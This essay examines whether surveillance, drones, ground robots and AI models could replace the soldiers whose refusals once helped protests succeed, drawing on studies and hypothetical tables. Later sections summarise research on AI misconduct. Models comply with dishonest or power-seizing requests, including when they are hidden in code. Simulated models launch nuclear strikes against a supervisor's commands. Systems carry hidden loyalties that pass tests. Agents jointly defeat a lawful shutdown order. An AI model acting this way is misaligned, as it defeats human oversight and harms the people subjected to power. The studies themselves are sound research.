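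### Face recognition and unrest in China

Comparing places with more and less of this equipment would not reliably show whether it reduces protest, because police buy more where there is more unrest. Beraja and colleagues first measured that tendency. They took 9,267 episodes of local unrest from 2014 to 2020 from GDELT, a database that extracts events from news reports, and matched them to contracts that police and other security agencies signed with face-recognition firms. When unrest in a prefecture, a large administrative district, rose by one standard deviation, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

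They then used the weather. Thunder or rain can affect whether people go out to protest, and no police department can order it. A statistical procedure chose, from 18 weather measures, the combinations that best predicted local unrest on days when unrest was also occurring elsewhere in China. The researchers asked whether the same weather led to less unrest where police had already bought more face recognition. In the basic version, the main result is roughly:

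Unrest = 0.92 × W − 0.23 × W × A + other factors

Weather that favours unrest has less effect where local security agencies have bought more face recognition. In a prefecture with average purchases, a rise of one standard deviation in how favourable the weather is raises unrest by 0.92. Where purchases are one standard deviation above average, the same rise in favourable weather raises unrest by 0.69, a quarter less. Purchases of face recognition and high-resolution cameras together cut the effect by at least half. Cameras alone made no detectable difference, which suggests that the reduction depends on people being recognised.

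Face recognition bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies had no detectable effect, so the result probably does not just reflect local governments that like technology. Past unrest and the career incentives of local politicians did not explain it either.

Still, the estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent range that runs from almost no reduction to a cut of about half. The estimate for hospitals and schools was 0.04, against 0.23 for the security agencies, but the margins of error are wide enough that the difference could be due to chance. Although the weather is random, the purchases are not, so an unmeasured difference between prefectures could still explain the reduction.

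The unrest in these data is also mostly minor. Only about a quarter of the episodes were protests, and the rest were demands and threats reported in the news. Few, if any, belonged to a campaign to bring down the government. The study is good evidence that face recognition can dampen local unrest, but it does not test what happens when hundreds of thousands of people are in the streets. Beraja and colleagues say they do not attribute China's political stability mainly to AI, though they add "(yet)".

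Their results on police hiring matter more for whether officers obey orders. A year after buying face recognition, police departments were hiring fewer people, and a larger share of the recruits worked at desks. The technology had therefore begun to replace some of the patrol officers that departments would otherwise have hired. Desk officers can also refuse orders, but they see protesters on a screen and are unlikely to meet a relative in the crowd.

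Software could eventually take over some of the desk work. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* notes that widely available language models can already classify texts, map social networks and write code, all of which are components of working surveillance systems. Neither this study nor the comparison by Sania and colleagues measures what happened to protest afterwards, so neither shows how the tools affect unrest.

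### Sixteen million informants

The political scientist Minxin Pei thinks outsiders overrate the machines. In *The Sentinel State* (2023), Pei describes Chinese surveillance as above all labour-intensive. About 16 million citizens, more than 1 percent of the population, belong to a network that informs on others, according to WBUR (2024), a Boston radio station that interviewed Pei. Pei estimates that the state routinely watches about 1 percent of the population, so there are roughly as many informants as targets.

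In an article for China Leadership Monitor, Pei calls labour and organisation the "backbone" of China's surveillance system. Face recognition and large databases let the party see far more than before, but they have many blind spots. Local officials and informants still do most of the work, such as checking the whereabouts of "Key Individuals", who include repeat petitioners, former soldiers and members of ethnic minorities. The party can call on so many people because it has a presence inside neighbourhood committees, state firms and universities.

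The size of the network does not show how much it contributes, since many informants may report little of use. Pei tells The Diplomat (2024) that combining labour-intensive tactics with advanced technology makes the system more effective. Pei's account and the weather study can both be right, because Pei describes what Chinese surveillance depends on, while Beraja and colleagues estimate what more face recognition adds to it.

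For a government worried about disobedience, informants have an advantage over soldiers. They don't have to hurt anyone, and they seldom learn what happened to the person they named. They can shirk by reporting nothing, but other informants won't see them do it, so one refusal does little to encourage the next. China's ruler still relies on his subjects for much of his surveillance, as La Boétie said rulers do, but this arrangement makes it difficult for them all to stop at once.

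### Drones above the crowd

On the evening of 28 November 2026, during protests against the government of Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, police in Tirana dropped tear gas on the crowd from drones. *À Tirana, des drones largueurs de gaz lacrymogène pour réprimer la contestation* (Sula, 2026) reports that the Albanian police had never done this before. The Ukrainian news agency UNN wrote only that they had "probably" used drones. *Shqipëria, vendi i parë në Evropë që thyen tabunë* (Burimi, 2026) calls Albania the first country in Europe to break the taboo on using drones this way. Outside Europe, Israeli forces had used the method on protesters at the Gaza fence in 2018, and Indian police had used it on farmers in 2024.

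The drones in Tirana supplemented the riot police, who also used water cannon and ordinary grenades. UNN counted 61 people hurt. OBCT's *Protests in Albania, Tirana is burning* (2026) describes two demonstrations that weekend that turned into violent clashes, with one protester in critical condition. It is unclear from these reports how much the drones helped clear the streets.

A drone pilot is safe whatever the crowd does, so protesters gain less by not threatening him than they would with troops on the ground. They also can't surround him and argue with him, as Beijing's residents did with the soldiers in the first convoys of 1989. If he refuses an order, his commander needs to find only one replacement.

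Most police drones carry cameras or loudspeakers. Police in Istanbul used loudspeaker drones to disperse people drinking in public, according to Bianet's *Turkish police deploy loudspeaker-equipped drones to disperse public drinkers* (2026). Such a drone can only give orders, so officers have to come if people ignore it.

In the United States, police increasingly send a drone to an emergency call before an officer arrives. Beryl Lipton writes on Techdirt's *surveillance drones* page that more than 1,000 public safety agencies, including fire departments, had permission to automate such flights by February 2026. The federal regulator issued more of these permits in the ten months after it simplified the process in April 2025 than in the previous seven years. Having a permit does not necessarily mean that an agency is running these flights, and officers still follow the drone to the call.

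### Machines that arrest and machines that kill

Machines have taken over arrest less than any other function. In June 2026 the Sacramento County sheriff's office published a video of a drone that found a suspect in the corner of a garage and pulled a knife from his hand with a magnet. Schneier, in *Robot Police Officers*, calls this "one small step towards robot police officers". But an officer in goggles flew the drone after negotiators had tried to talk the man out, and the drone could not handcuff him.

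Police have also killed with a remote-controlled machine. In July 2016, officers in Dallas detonated explosives on a bomb-disposal robot to kill a gunman who had killed five of their colleagues. The target was one armed man rather than a crowd, and the officers decided on the attack themselves.

American rules on armed police drones are unsettled. New Orleans banned weapons on police drones in 2024, but 404 Media reported in 2026 that the city's police department had published a draft policy that would allow them. The police told the city council that the drones they were about to buy would be unarmed. Guariglia (2026), in *Lawmakers Must Act Now to Prevent Armed Police Drones*, wants legislators to act before armed drones spread. Guariglia's organisation, the digital-rights group EFF, wants a ban that covers pepper spray, rubber bullets and tasers as well as deadly weapons.

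Ukraine has gone much further with ground robots, though in war rather than policing. Its Defence Ministry counted 7,511 supply and evacuation missions by ground robots in January 2026 and 25,143 in August, according to Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine’s ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (2026). Bidochko's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (2026) reports that in the 3rd Assault Brigade, about 95 percent of robot tasks are logistics or evacuation and only 2 percent are combat.

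The robots that do fight can kill without infantry nearby. *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine’s front line* (Noone, 2026) describes how operators killed five Russian soldiers near Dobropillya with three aerial drones and two ground robots. But *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) reports that Russian drones stopped that attack.

The Third Army Corps, one of Ukraine's leading formations, wants robots to replace about a third of its frontline troops by the end of 2026. *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, describes operators in a command centre using handheld controllers to fire machine guns at a tree line they see on a screen, while mechanics prepare the next vehicles in a workshop. The robots have trouble with physical obstacles and cannot clear a building or a trench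 as infantry can.

The robots have replaced soldiers at the front, but people remain in the chain of command. Ukraine adopted them to keep its troops alive rather than to remove people who might disobey, and an operator can still refuse to fire, as a rifleman can. It is unknown whether operators would be as likely as riflemen to refuse an order to fire on unarmed compatriots. The war provides no evidence on this, because Ukrainian operators are firing at invaders.

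At least two Russian soldiers have surrendered to the corps's robots, which is perhaps the closest a machine has come to making an arrest. The soldiers had good reason to think the robots would kill them otherwise. To arrest protesters who sit down in a square and link arms, a machine would have to carry them away, and the Ukrainian robots are badly suited to that. A government willing to kill protesters could use less capable machines than one that wanted to arrest them.

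### Could machines have caused the decline?

The dates rule out automation as the original cause. Chenoweth and Shay date the fall in success from 2001, and Dahl and colleagues find that protest's effect on democratisation peaked just before 2000. By about 2010, protest no longer had a detectable link with the removal of rulers. The Chinese contract records begin only in 2013, and the number of new face-recognition contracts grew steadily from then on. The Gaza drones came in 2018 and Ukraine's first fully robotic ground operation in late 2024.

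Automation also came too late to explain the drop in defection that Holmberg found, because those data end in 2013.

Automation could still have made things worse for protesters in the late 2010s. Chinese firms were selling surveillance systems abroad by 2015, and by 2019 a bibliography from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, covered government purchases of AI surveillance in 75 countries. Beraja and colleagues found that winning a contract from security agencies in a place with recent unrest roughly tripled a firm's chance of starting to export.

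By a rough calculation, automated surveillance could explain about an eighth of the fall in nonviolent campaigns' success between the 1990s and the 2010s. If the 96 campaigns of the 2010s had succeeded as often as those of the 1990s, there would have been about 30 more victories. The estimate assumes that half of the 96 began after 2014, that a third of those faced effective automated surveillance, and that it cut their chance of success from 50 to 25 percent. Surveillance would then have prevented four victories among 16 campaigns. These assumptions are invented and probably overstate the effect, since most governments had only begun to install such systems.

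Older kinds of surveillance match the timing of the decline better than facial recognition does. Governments could tap telephones and read emails long before computers could recognise faces in a crowd. China's spending on domestic security rose twenty-fourfold between 1991 and 2020, according to WBUR. If better monitoring helped to cause the decline, for most of the period it probably did so by helping human enforcers, who still had to read the messages and make the arrests.

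There is also little sign in recent uprisings that machines have replaced soldiers and police. Iran's government relied on armed men in all 31 provinces in January 2026, and in Madagascar one army unit decided the outcome. A proper test would compare defection and success in countries with and without automated systems, but the most detailed data on defection end in 2013, the year the Chinese contract records begin.

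## Whether automated forces would obey any ruler

In 2016, when most of the debate about autonomous weapons concerned wars between states, the American researcher Heather Roff thought authoritarian rulers might want them mainly for use at home. Such rulers have always relied on people to terrorise the population, Roff wrote on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, and people are "easily corruptible, insincere, jealous, and fickle". A ruler therefore has to keep them content with money and status, which autonomous weapons don't need.

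Later writers widened the claim. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that governments have served people tolerably well largely because states have needed their help as soldiers, taxpayers, workers and officials. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), worry about a sudden seizure of power, in democracies as well as dictatorships. Some past coups needed only a few battalions that could keep other forces from intervening, so a plotter might succeed with machines long before an army was fully automated.

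MacAskill and Moorhouse write in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that machine loyalty could be permanent. A regime's human supporters grow old, and their children may think differently, but the regime could save a perfectly loyal model and keep replacing its automated forces with new copies.

In its full form, the argument needs four things to be true:

- Machines can do what soldiers and police do to a crowd.
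- They carry out whatever orders they receive.
- The ruler, and nobody else, controls them.
- The ruler needs no one else's cooperation.

Machines cannot yet do all of this work, as Ukraine's robots show, and Forethought assumes AI far more capable than that of 2025. But a reader who commented on Roff's post suggested that even robots requiring constant human supervision would let a ruler manage with fewer people. Digital records would show what each operator did, and a few armed loyalists could watch many unarmed operators in one building. Robots might also create fewer martyrs, because police who are in no danger have less reason to shoot. If so, repression would be less likely to backfire.

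### The people a ruler would still need

Roff expected readers to object that no leader survives without large institutions, whose staff want something in return for their support. Roff accepted that this had been true of nearly every regime so far, but replied that a ruler who did not have to reward the people who carry out violence might intimidate the others into supporting him.

Intimidation works better on some helpers than on others. A frightened clerk can still stamp permits, but an engineer who resents the regime could damage its machines in ways few people would notice, and a foreign supplier is beyond the regime's reach. Still, these people are a weaker check on a ruler than soldiers are, because they are unarmed and would face whatever machines were still running.

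*Gradual Disempowerment* points to rentier states, which live on oil or similar income and can more easily neglect people whose taxes they do not need. If AI did most of a country's work, the government could tax the profits and ignore a tax strike. But a ruler could probably buy enough riot-control machines well before AI did most of the work. He would then have an obedient police force but still need people to go to work, so a general strike could hurt him more than a march.

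Readers of *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, a 2026 forum post that makes a similar argument to Roff's, disagreed about whether force would then be enough. One held that no number of robots could secure mines against a truly hostile population unless the ruler was willing to kill or displace the people living there. Another replied that a government with robots to guard the mines and make more robots would not need those people to think it legitimate. A third said the disagreement depended on the ruler's willingness to kill. Some rulers are willing to kill on a large scale. Iran's government killed thousands of protesters in January 2026, though it still needed the survivors' labour afterwards.

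### Distance from the crowd

The best-known experiments on obedience suggest that people operating machines would refuse orders less often than soldiers in the street. In 1961 and 1962, the American psychologist Stanley Milgram recruited volunteers for what he said was a study of learning. Each time a "learner" made a mistake, the volunteer was told to give him a stronger electric shock, up to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake.

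*Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 versions of Milgram's experiment, with 740 volunteers. Overall, 43.6 percent went to the maximum of 450 volts, but the share varied widely between versions.

| Version of the experiment | Went to 450 volts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Learner in another room, does not cry out | 26 of 40 | 65% |
| Learner in another room, cries out | 25 of 40 | 63% |
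| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 | 40% |
| Volunteer holds the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 | 30% |
| Learner is the volunteer's friend or relative | 3 of 20 | 15% |
| Volunteer reads the questions, someone else gives the shocks | 37 of 40 | 93% |
| Two other apparent volunteers refuse to go on | 4 of 40 | 10% |
| Experimenter leaves the room | 9 of 40 | 23% |

Volunteers obeyed less when they were close to the victim and more when they were close to the person in charge. Haslam and colleagues found that both kinds of distance mattered after allowing for other differences between versions of the experiment. A conscript at a barricade is near the crowd, which may include his relatives, and some way from his general, while a drone pilot at headquarters is far from the crowd and may have a commander standing behind him.

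The volunteers who only read out the questions were the most obedient. An official who approves a list of targets and leaves the rest to a machine is in much the same position. When two others refused, nearly everyone stopped. An operator who works alone among machines would have no colleagues whose refusal could encourage him to refuse too.

The groups were small, and archival research has found troubling discrepancies between Milgram's public account and what happened in the laboratory. Unlike soldiers, the volunteers also faced no court martial if they stopped. The differences between versions of the experiment are therefore more useful than any single percentage. When volunteers were free to choose the voltage, only 1 of 40 went up to 450 volts, which suggests that most of those who reached it in other versions were not acting out of cruelty.

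### People and language models given the same dishonest orders

Without a human operator, whether a wrongful order is carried out depends on how the machine responds. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, gave people and language models the same instructions. In one task, 390 participants wrote instructions for an agent to report ten die rolls for them. Participants earned more for higher numbers, so some told the agent to cheat as much as possible. The agents were either other people, whom the researchers paid to comply, or one of four language models. A second task offered the chance to evade a tax that went to the Red Cross.

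| Who received the fully dishonest instructions | Share carried out |
|---|---|
| People, across both tasks | about 25–40% |
| Language models, tax task | about 60% |
| Language models, die task | about 95% |

The researchers then added warnings. In the die task, three of the four models still mostly cheated after a reminder that dishonesty violates fairness. The most effective warning was an outright ban on misreporting at the end of the user's own instructions, which a ruler who wanted the order carried out would be unlikely to add.

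The comparison is a reason not to assume that a machine will refuse as readily as people do if nobody has trained it to. The percentages are not estimates of how often soldiers or machines would shoot. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and a person who refused to cheat lost only a little money.

The same researchers found that people were less honest when they could leave the details to a machine. When participants reported the die rolls themselves, 95 percent were honest. About 75 percent were honest when they had to write explicit rules for a machine, about half when they chose the examples that would train it, and only about 15 percent when they set a dial between accuracy and profit.

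In a human chain of command, someone has to turn a president's wish for an empty square into an order to fire, and that person may balk. If a machine accepted "clear the square by midnight" as a goal, nobody would have to give the order to fire, which may matter as much as the machine's own obedience. Automation could then remove some of the hesitation at the top of the chain as well as at the bottom.

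### Will a model help someone take power?

Newer models have more training in what to refuse, and researchers have begun to test whether this training covers seizures of power. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested how 12 American and 12 Chinese models responded to requests. Some users wanted to gain power at nobody's expense, some wanted another party to lose it, and some wanted to take it for themselves.

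| Request | Refused, average of 24 models |
|---|---|
| User gains power and nobody loses any | 3.1% |
| Another party loses power and the user gains none | 14.5% |
| User takes power from another party | 23.6% |
| – from an individual | 13.8% |
| – from a whole society | 41.3% |
| Sensitive request that shifts no power | 20.3% |

The models were more cautious when more people stood to lose, but they still gave substantial help with nearly six in ten requests to take power from a society. Some of that help may have been harmless, since the requests did not specify violence or any other means, and some were about fiction. Martorell and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning, which may have changed the results.

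Refusal rates varied widely between models. Across all the power-related requests, the most cautious model refused 35.1 percent and the least cautious only 1 percent. The lower figure matters more if a ruler can choose his supplier. The odds of refusing a power grab roughly doubled when the user claimed to be an AI agent, which is more encouraging for designers of automated forces, in which orders might pass from one AI system to another.

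Andrew Hall, a political scientist at Stanford, tested how AI models respond to requests that an authoritarian government might make. In Free Systems' *The Dictatorship Eval*, Hall reports that some models refused when asked directly, but all of them complied when the request was hidden in code. Live in the Future's *The Alignment Tax* reports that refusal rates among 20 models on the test ranged from 91 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to zero for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. It adds that Llama is much less capable. A ruler who wants an obedient model might therefore have to accept a less capable one, at least until compliant models improve.

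Automated forces may be easier than soldiers to deceive about their targets. Officers can tell a conscript that the people in front of him are foreign agents, but he can see for himself that they are his neighbours. A model receives only what its operators' software passes on, and that software could label a crowd of students as an enemy column.

All these tests used chatbots. According to Forethought, military AI in 2025 was designed only to follow instructions, and human operators were responsible for keeping within the law. A tracked robot armed with a machine gun may not be trained to refuse any orders.

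### Whose orders?

*Algorithmic A-Legality* expresses doubt that machines can be loyal. It concludes that AI will make authoritarian states less secure, because these states cannot imprison a program or appeal to its devotion to the party.

This objection is weaker than it sounds, because a ruler threatens and inspires soldiers to keep them from disobeying, and he would not need to do either with a machine that reliably carried out orders. It does apply to systems that work out their own methods, because their makers cannot predict everything they will do. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes simulations in which language models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's commands. The models were older and the wars were imaginary, but even if real systems disobeyed in this way, it would not help protesters, because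 they need a force that refuses to fire and a faulty machine might instead ignore an order to stop.

Automated forces that always followed orders might still obey someone other than the ruler. Forethought describes AI systems with secret loyalties, which would pass every test and later act for whoever had arranged their training. It thinks the head of an AI company would be best placed to arrange this. Hackers might also take over many machines at once, especially if AI from a single developer had designed most of them and they shared the same flaws. A ruler who used such machines to avoid relying on disloyal generals would instead rely on a software company.

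Control can also fail without a traitor or an intruder. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) analyses an invented system in which five AI agents help run a government's computers. The government lawfully orders the shutdown of a dangerous program. One agent is allowed to classify the program as critical and create a standby copy, which the order does not cover because the copy did not exist when the order was issued. Another agent is allowed to restart critical programs. Together they bring the program back, each acting within its permissions.

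No single agent could defeat the order from the starting position, but 10 of the 31 possible groups of agents could. Sahoo and Shenk worked this out by hand for one design and ran no experiment, so the result is not an estimate of how often such failures would happen. They also note that a faction or supplier can keep full control of a system after the lawful authority has lost it. Protesters might then persuade a ruler to call off his machines, only to find that he no longer controlled them.

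### Machines designed to refuse

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has tried to give a machine something like a soldier's power to refuse. The constitution it published in January 2026 and uses to train Claude says that people who seize power illegitimately have always needed many others to cooperate. It asks Claude to think of itself as one of those "many hands". Just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks it to.

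The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, so a specialised version for an army might follow different rules. Under the constitution, Claude should also prioritise not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current period of AI development. A model that followed both instructions would refuse the order but would not resist the people entitled to retrain it.

Forethought proposes a broader rule, that AI systems should follow the law and refuse to help anyone break it. This is hard to specify because two authorities may each claim to be the lawful one in a constitutional crisis, and some steps towards a coup are legal. A leader could also use capable AI advisers to draft justifications that the machines would accept.

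Forethought designed its safeguards for democracies, but most of the maximalist campaigns in the datasets faced autocrats, who can change the law. The Chinese government, for example, declared martial law before it sent troops into Beijing in 1989. A law-following robot might refuse to massacre protesters if its rules included international law, but it would probably arrest them for breaking a curfew.

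Training models to refuse requests can work against protesters. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) found that safety-trained models routinely refuse to help users get around rules, including unjust rules and those imposed by an illegitimate authority. Such a model might refuse to help a protester evade a curfew but still help the police enforce it.

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models and found that Chinese-developed ones were much more likely to refuse a political request about China than the same request about a foreign or fictional country. They refused requests to mobilise people more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the mobilisation was peaceful and supported the government. The study shows that a model's refusals can match what a government fears, but it does not establish whether Chinese regulation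 caused the pattern, since the models also differ in their training data and design.

### Taking the refusal out again

Whoever trains a machine to refuse orders can usually retrain it to obey them. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards it recommends, but argues that a government cannot rewrite a supplier's contract on its own, that other powerful people might resist the change, and that many leaders would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. These are good reasons to build safeguards in a democracy that still has independent courts and companies, but the safeguards offer little protection where the ruler owns the developer or can download a model and retrain it.

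Retraining automated forces would be easier than purging an army, because a ruler could alter one model and copy the change to every machine that used it.

Using identical machines could also help the protesters, because a ruler might lose his whole automated force at once if the designers' safeguards survived. Machines that received the same order and the same information would mostly respond alike, without having to guess what the others would do, as soldiers must. In the ten-unit illustration, they would behave like units that act together.

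That possibility should worry elected governments too, because a machine able to refuse a dictator could also refuse to defend a parliament against an armed mob if it misjudged the situation or someone deceived it. In Sahoo and Shenk's invented system, a stop order becomes void if a security agent flags the person who issued it as suspicious. This rule may protect against impostors, but it also gives the agents a second way to defeat a lawful order.

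People could keep the veto instead of giving it to machines. Forethought suggests that no single person should be able to command enough military AI to stage a coup, and that orders should pass through several officials or need their approval, perhaps with a veto for judges. A ruler would then again depend on people who could refuse, but there might be only a few of them, all known to him.

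## How success and defection figures would behave under automated enforcement

No government has yet automated enough of its enforcement to shift the worldwide figures on protest campaigns. One can still work out how each figure should change if governments did, but much depends on how protesters respond. People who expect to lose may not protest at all, and the datasets don't include campaigns that never start.

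### Campaigns that never start

The result is a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the data include only the protests people dared to start. Ritter and Conrad (2016), in *Preventing and Responding to Dissent*, describe two ways this can happen. A government may prevent protests with curfews, surveillance or the arrest of organisers, so researchers see repression but no protest. Or people may expect a violent response and stay at home, so researchers see neither. Groups that protest anyway are likely to have more resolve, meaning they want change more or will endure more to get it. Ritter and Conrad expect resolve to be greatest in groups the government has already tried to stop.

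Ritter and Conrad used rainfall to test how protest affects repression. Rain keeps some people off the streets but should not affect a government's decision to repress, because the people making that decision are not out in the rain. They matched daily rainfall to reports of protest and repression in 1,159 African provinces from 1990 to 2012 and 48 American states from 1974 to 1995, and used only the variation in protest that rainfall could explain. More protest led to more repression where governments were unlikely to repress in advance. Where governments were likely to do so, they found no detectable effect. Their explanation is that a government whose preventive measures have failed has no obvious next step, so it may repress more harshly or give way.

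The lack of a link in Africa is notable because coders there looked only for repression that responded to a particular protest, which should have made a link easier to find. But an imprecise estimate can also produce a null result. Ritter and Conrad did not study whether protests succeeded, so applying their argument to success rates takes a further step.

Suppose 100 groups want to bring down their governments, and each starts a campaign only if it has at least a 30 percent chance of winning. Automated enforcement then lowers every group's chance by 15 percentage points.

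| Groups | Chance of winning before | Chance of winning after | Start a campaign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 strong groups | 70% | 55% | Before and after |
| 40 middling groups | 40% | 25% | Only before |
| 40 weak groups | 20% | 5% | Never |

In a hypothetical example, 60 groups start campaigns before automation and 30 win, a success rate of 50 percent. After automation, 20 start campaigns and 11 win, a rate of 55 percent. The success rate rises even though every group's chances are worse and the number of victories falls by almost two thirds.

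In this example the success rate falls only while protesters overestimate their chances. If the middling groups did not know that their chances had dropped, 60 campaigns would start, 21 would win, and the rate would fall to 35 percent. Once those groups learned from their defeats and stopped protesting, the rate would rise to 55 percent. The success rate could therefore recover because many people had given up protesting.

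As long as people judge their chances correctly, the success rate of protests cannot stay below the lowest chance of winning they will accept, however strong the government becomes. Automated enforcement may also change that minimum. If machines killed more readily than police, people might demand a better chance of winning before they took part, which would raise the success rate. If machines mostly arrested people without hurting them, more people might join protests that were unlikely to succeed, and the rate would fall.

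The example assumes that people decide whether to protest based on their chance of success, whereas Ritter and Conrad write about resolve, and resolute people are not necessarily likely to win. People with nothing left to lose may march with a 5 percent chance of success, and if they are the only ones still protesting, the success rate will fall and stay low. Automation could therefore raise or lower the rate in the long run, depending on who still protests.

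Even without automated enforcement, nearly 60 percent of autocratic regimes have never faced a major nonviolent campaign, according to *Personalization of power and mass uprisings in dictatorships*. In the years after Turkmenistan's independence in 1991, President Saparmurat Niyazov gave key posts to his clansmen. The security forces drove many dissidents abroad and broke up protests of a few hundred people in July 1995 before they could grow. A country where no campaign starts has no effect on the worldwide success rate, whether people don't protest because they are content or because they are terrified. Adding more obscure failures to the lists, as the NEVER dataset does, cannot fix this, because it adds only protests that took place.

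### What would happen to each figure

The middle column of this table lists predictions derived from the arguments above and in earlier sections, and the last column lists what researchers have observed. Most of the observed changes began before automated enforcement was widespread, so they are a baseline for future comparisons rather than a test of the predictions.

| Figure | Derived: as automation rises | Observed so far |
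|---|---|---|
| Success rate | Falls at first, then may recover | Lower since 2001, under 34% in the 2010s |
| Number of campaigns | Falls, if people believe the machines work | Record number in the 2010s |
| Size of campaigns | Could go either way | Datasets disagree |
| Defection | Falls, even if people are no more loyal | Recorded share fell by almost half after 2000 |
| Deaths | Total probably falls, deaths per protest could go either way | State violence about the same in the 2000s and 2010s |
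| Removal of leaders | Protest removes fewer | No detectable link with protest since about 2010 |

The number of campaigns has so far moved in the opposite direction from the prediction. Dahl and colleagues find that the share of autocracies with a current or recent campaign peaked around 1989 and again around 2012. It then declined somewhat but was still high by historical standards in 2019, when their data end. If fear of machines was already keeping people at home by then, the effect was too small to show in this figure.

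Campaign size is harder to predict. Police who can identify organisers early may keep crowds small. But people who think that only an enormous crowd could overwhelm the machines may wait until they can gather one, so the campaigns that do start would be larger. Past trends are no clearer, since Chenoweth's figures and the OMG data show opposite trends after 2010. Dahl and colleagues also checked NAVCO and found that the median campaign was slightly smaller in the 2000s and 2010s than in the two decades before, perhaps partly because researchers got better at finding small movements.

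A low defection figure can mean that the people ordered to repress were loyal, or that few people received the order. If a government sends 10,000 police against a crowd and 30 percent refuse, a coder looking for large-scale defection would probably record the 3,000 refusals. If machines replace nine tenths of the police and 30 percent of the rest refuse, the coder might miss the 300 refusals, even though the police are just as disloyal as before. To tell the two situations apart, coders would have to record how many people received the order as well as how many refused it.

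Automation would also change the relative frequency of the forms of disobedience that Dahl and colleagues distinguish. A drone pilot can pretend the battery is flat but has little reason to defect to the rebels. A technician at a private supplier who switches off the network may help the protesters more than a deserting battalion would, but she would not appear in a dataset of defections by security forces.

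General ratings of stability could even improve. The Fragile States Index's security apparatus indicator covers mutinies and coups, among other threats, so a government that replaced its mutinous soldiers with machines would do better on that part of the indicator. The indicator also covers whether citizens trust the security forces, and lower trust might worsen the rating.

The total number of deaths depends on how many confrontations take place and how many people die in each. Deterrence would reduce the number of confrontations, but researchers disagree about how governments would respond to those that remain. Ritter and Conrad think a government has no clear best response to people who have already defied its preventive measures. Chin, Song and Wright reply that it still has good reasons to use force, because the protesters may have overestimated their chances and a show of strength deters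 the next group. They found more repression by personalised forces, which supports their view, at least for enforcers who reliably obey. However, machines might kill less often than frightened police. A year without deaths could therefore mean that the machines used restraint or that people were too deterred to protest.

Leaders would still lose power through elections, illness and coups, so the total number who leave office might barely change. It is more useful to compare leaders who faced mass protest with those who did not, as Dahl and colleagues did. But the difference between the two groups has been undetectable since about 2010, so it can hardly fall further, and automation could make protesters' position worse without visibly changing it.

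All of these figures also miss concessions that governments make because they fear protest. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes the implicit threat of unrest as a check on state power. If that threat weakened, a government might raise bread prices or postpone an election where it would once have backed down, and this could happen without a campaign starting. To detect this loss, researchers would have to track how often governments withdraw unpopular plans before anyone protests.

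### How slowly the figures would warn

Suppose researchers compare two successive periods with 30 nonviolent campaigns in each. At the pace of the 2010s, each period would last about three years. For most of the post-war era it would have lasted longer, since Chenoweth and Shay list only 389 campaigns, both violent and nonviolent, from 1945 to 2013.

If 34 percent of the campaigns in the first period succeed, the margin of error is:

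1.96 × √(0.34 × 0.66 / 30) ≈ 0.17

The true chance of success could therefore be anywhere from about 17 to 51 percent. Now suppose that the rate halves to 17 percent in the second period, which means roughly five victories instead of ten. The usual test divides the fall by the amount of random variation one would expect:

z = (0.34 − 0.17) / √(0.255 × 0.745 × (1/30 + 1/30)) ≈ 1.5

Here 0.255 is the success rate for the two periods combined. By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant if z is at least 1.96. A gap this large would appear about 13 percent of the time even if nothing had changed.

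If the success rate halved, researchers comparing 30 campaigns from before the change with 30 from after it would have only about one chance in three of detecting the drop. To have four chances in five, they would need about 100 campaigns in each period, or roughly a decade of campaigns on each side of the change. Because uprisings come in waves, the actual wait would be longer.

Deterrence could delay the warning further by reducing the number of campaigns. If the success rate halved and the number of campaigns in the second period dropped to 10, z would be only about 1.0. But the drop in campaigns would be easy to detect, since even a fall from 30 to 15 gives a z of about 2.2 if campaigns start independently. The number of campaigns may therefore give an earlier warning than the success rate, although it could also fall for good reasons, such as better government.

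Changes in the defection rate would take the longest to detect because defection is rare. Holmberg found it in 13.5 percent of nonviolent campaign-years from 2000 to 2013. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a further halving, researchers would need about 300 campaign-years in each period. At the rate campaign-years accumulated in Holmberg's data, that would take about 25 years. Someone would first have to update the datasets, since Dahl and colleagues' data end in 2013 and Johnson's end in 2017.

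For people who want to protect the right to protest, a fall from ten victories to five would be a good reason to investigate, even if z had not reached 1.96, the usual threshold for statistical significance. The fall would not show that machines were responsible, but by the time the evidence was firm, the machines might be hard to remove. Fujimoto and Benz raise the same concern about military AI, where human control may shrink so gradually that nobody notices until people have given up authority. They suggest that something like time-series forecasting might detect the change before the worst effects. Protest outcomes would accumulate too slowly for this, but a yearly record of who can still refuse orders might work.

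### Three possible futures

The figures would also depend on whether the machines helped human police, replaced most of them, or refused unlawful orders. All the predictions in this table are derived.

| | Machines assist police | Machines replace most police | Machines refuse unlawful orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of campaigns | Somewhat lower | Much lower | Higher, if people trust the machines to refuse |
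| Success rate | Lower | Lower, then may recover | Higher |
| Recorded defection | Somewhat lower | Near zero | Near zero, unless coders count machines |
| Deaths | Little change | Fewer in total | Fewer |
| Other causes of the same pattern | Informers, phone tapping, weaker movements | Foreign recruits, a small loyal force, prosperity | Weaker rulers, foreign pressure, rulers who doubt their troops |

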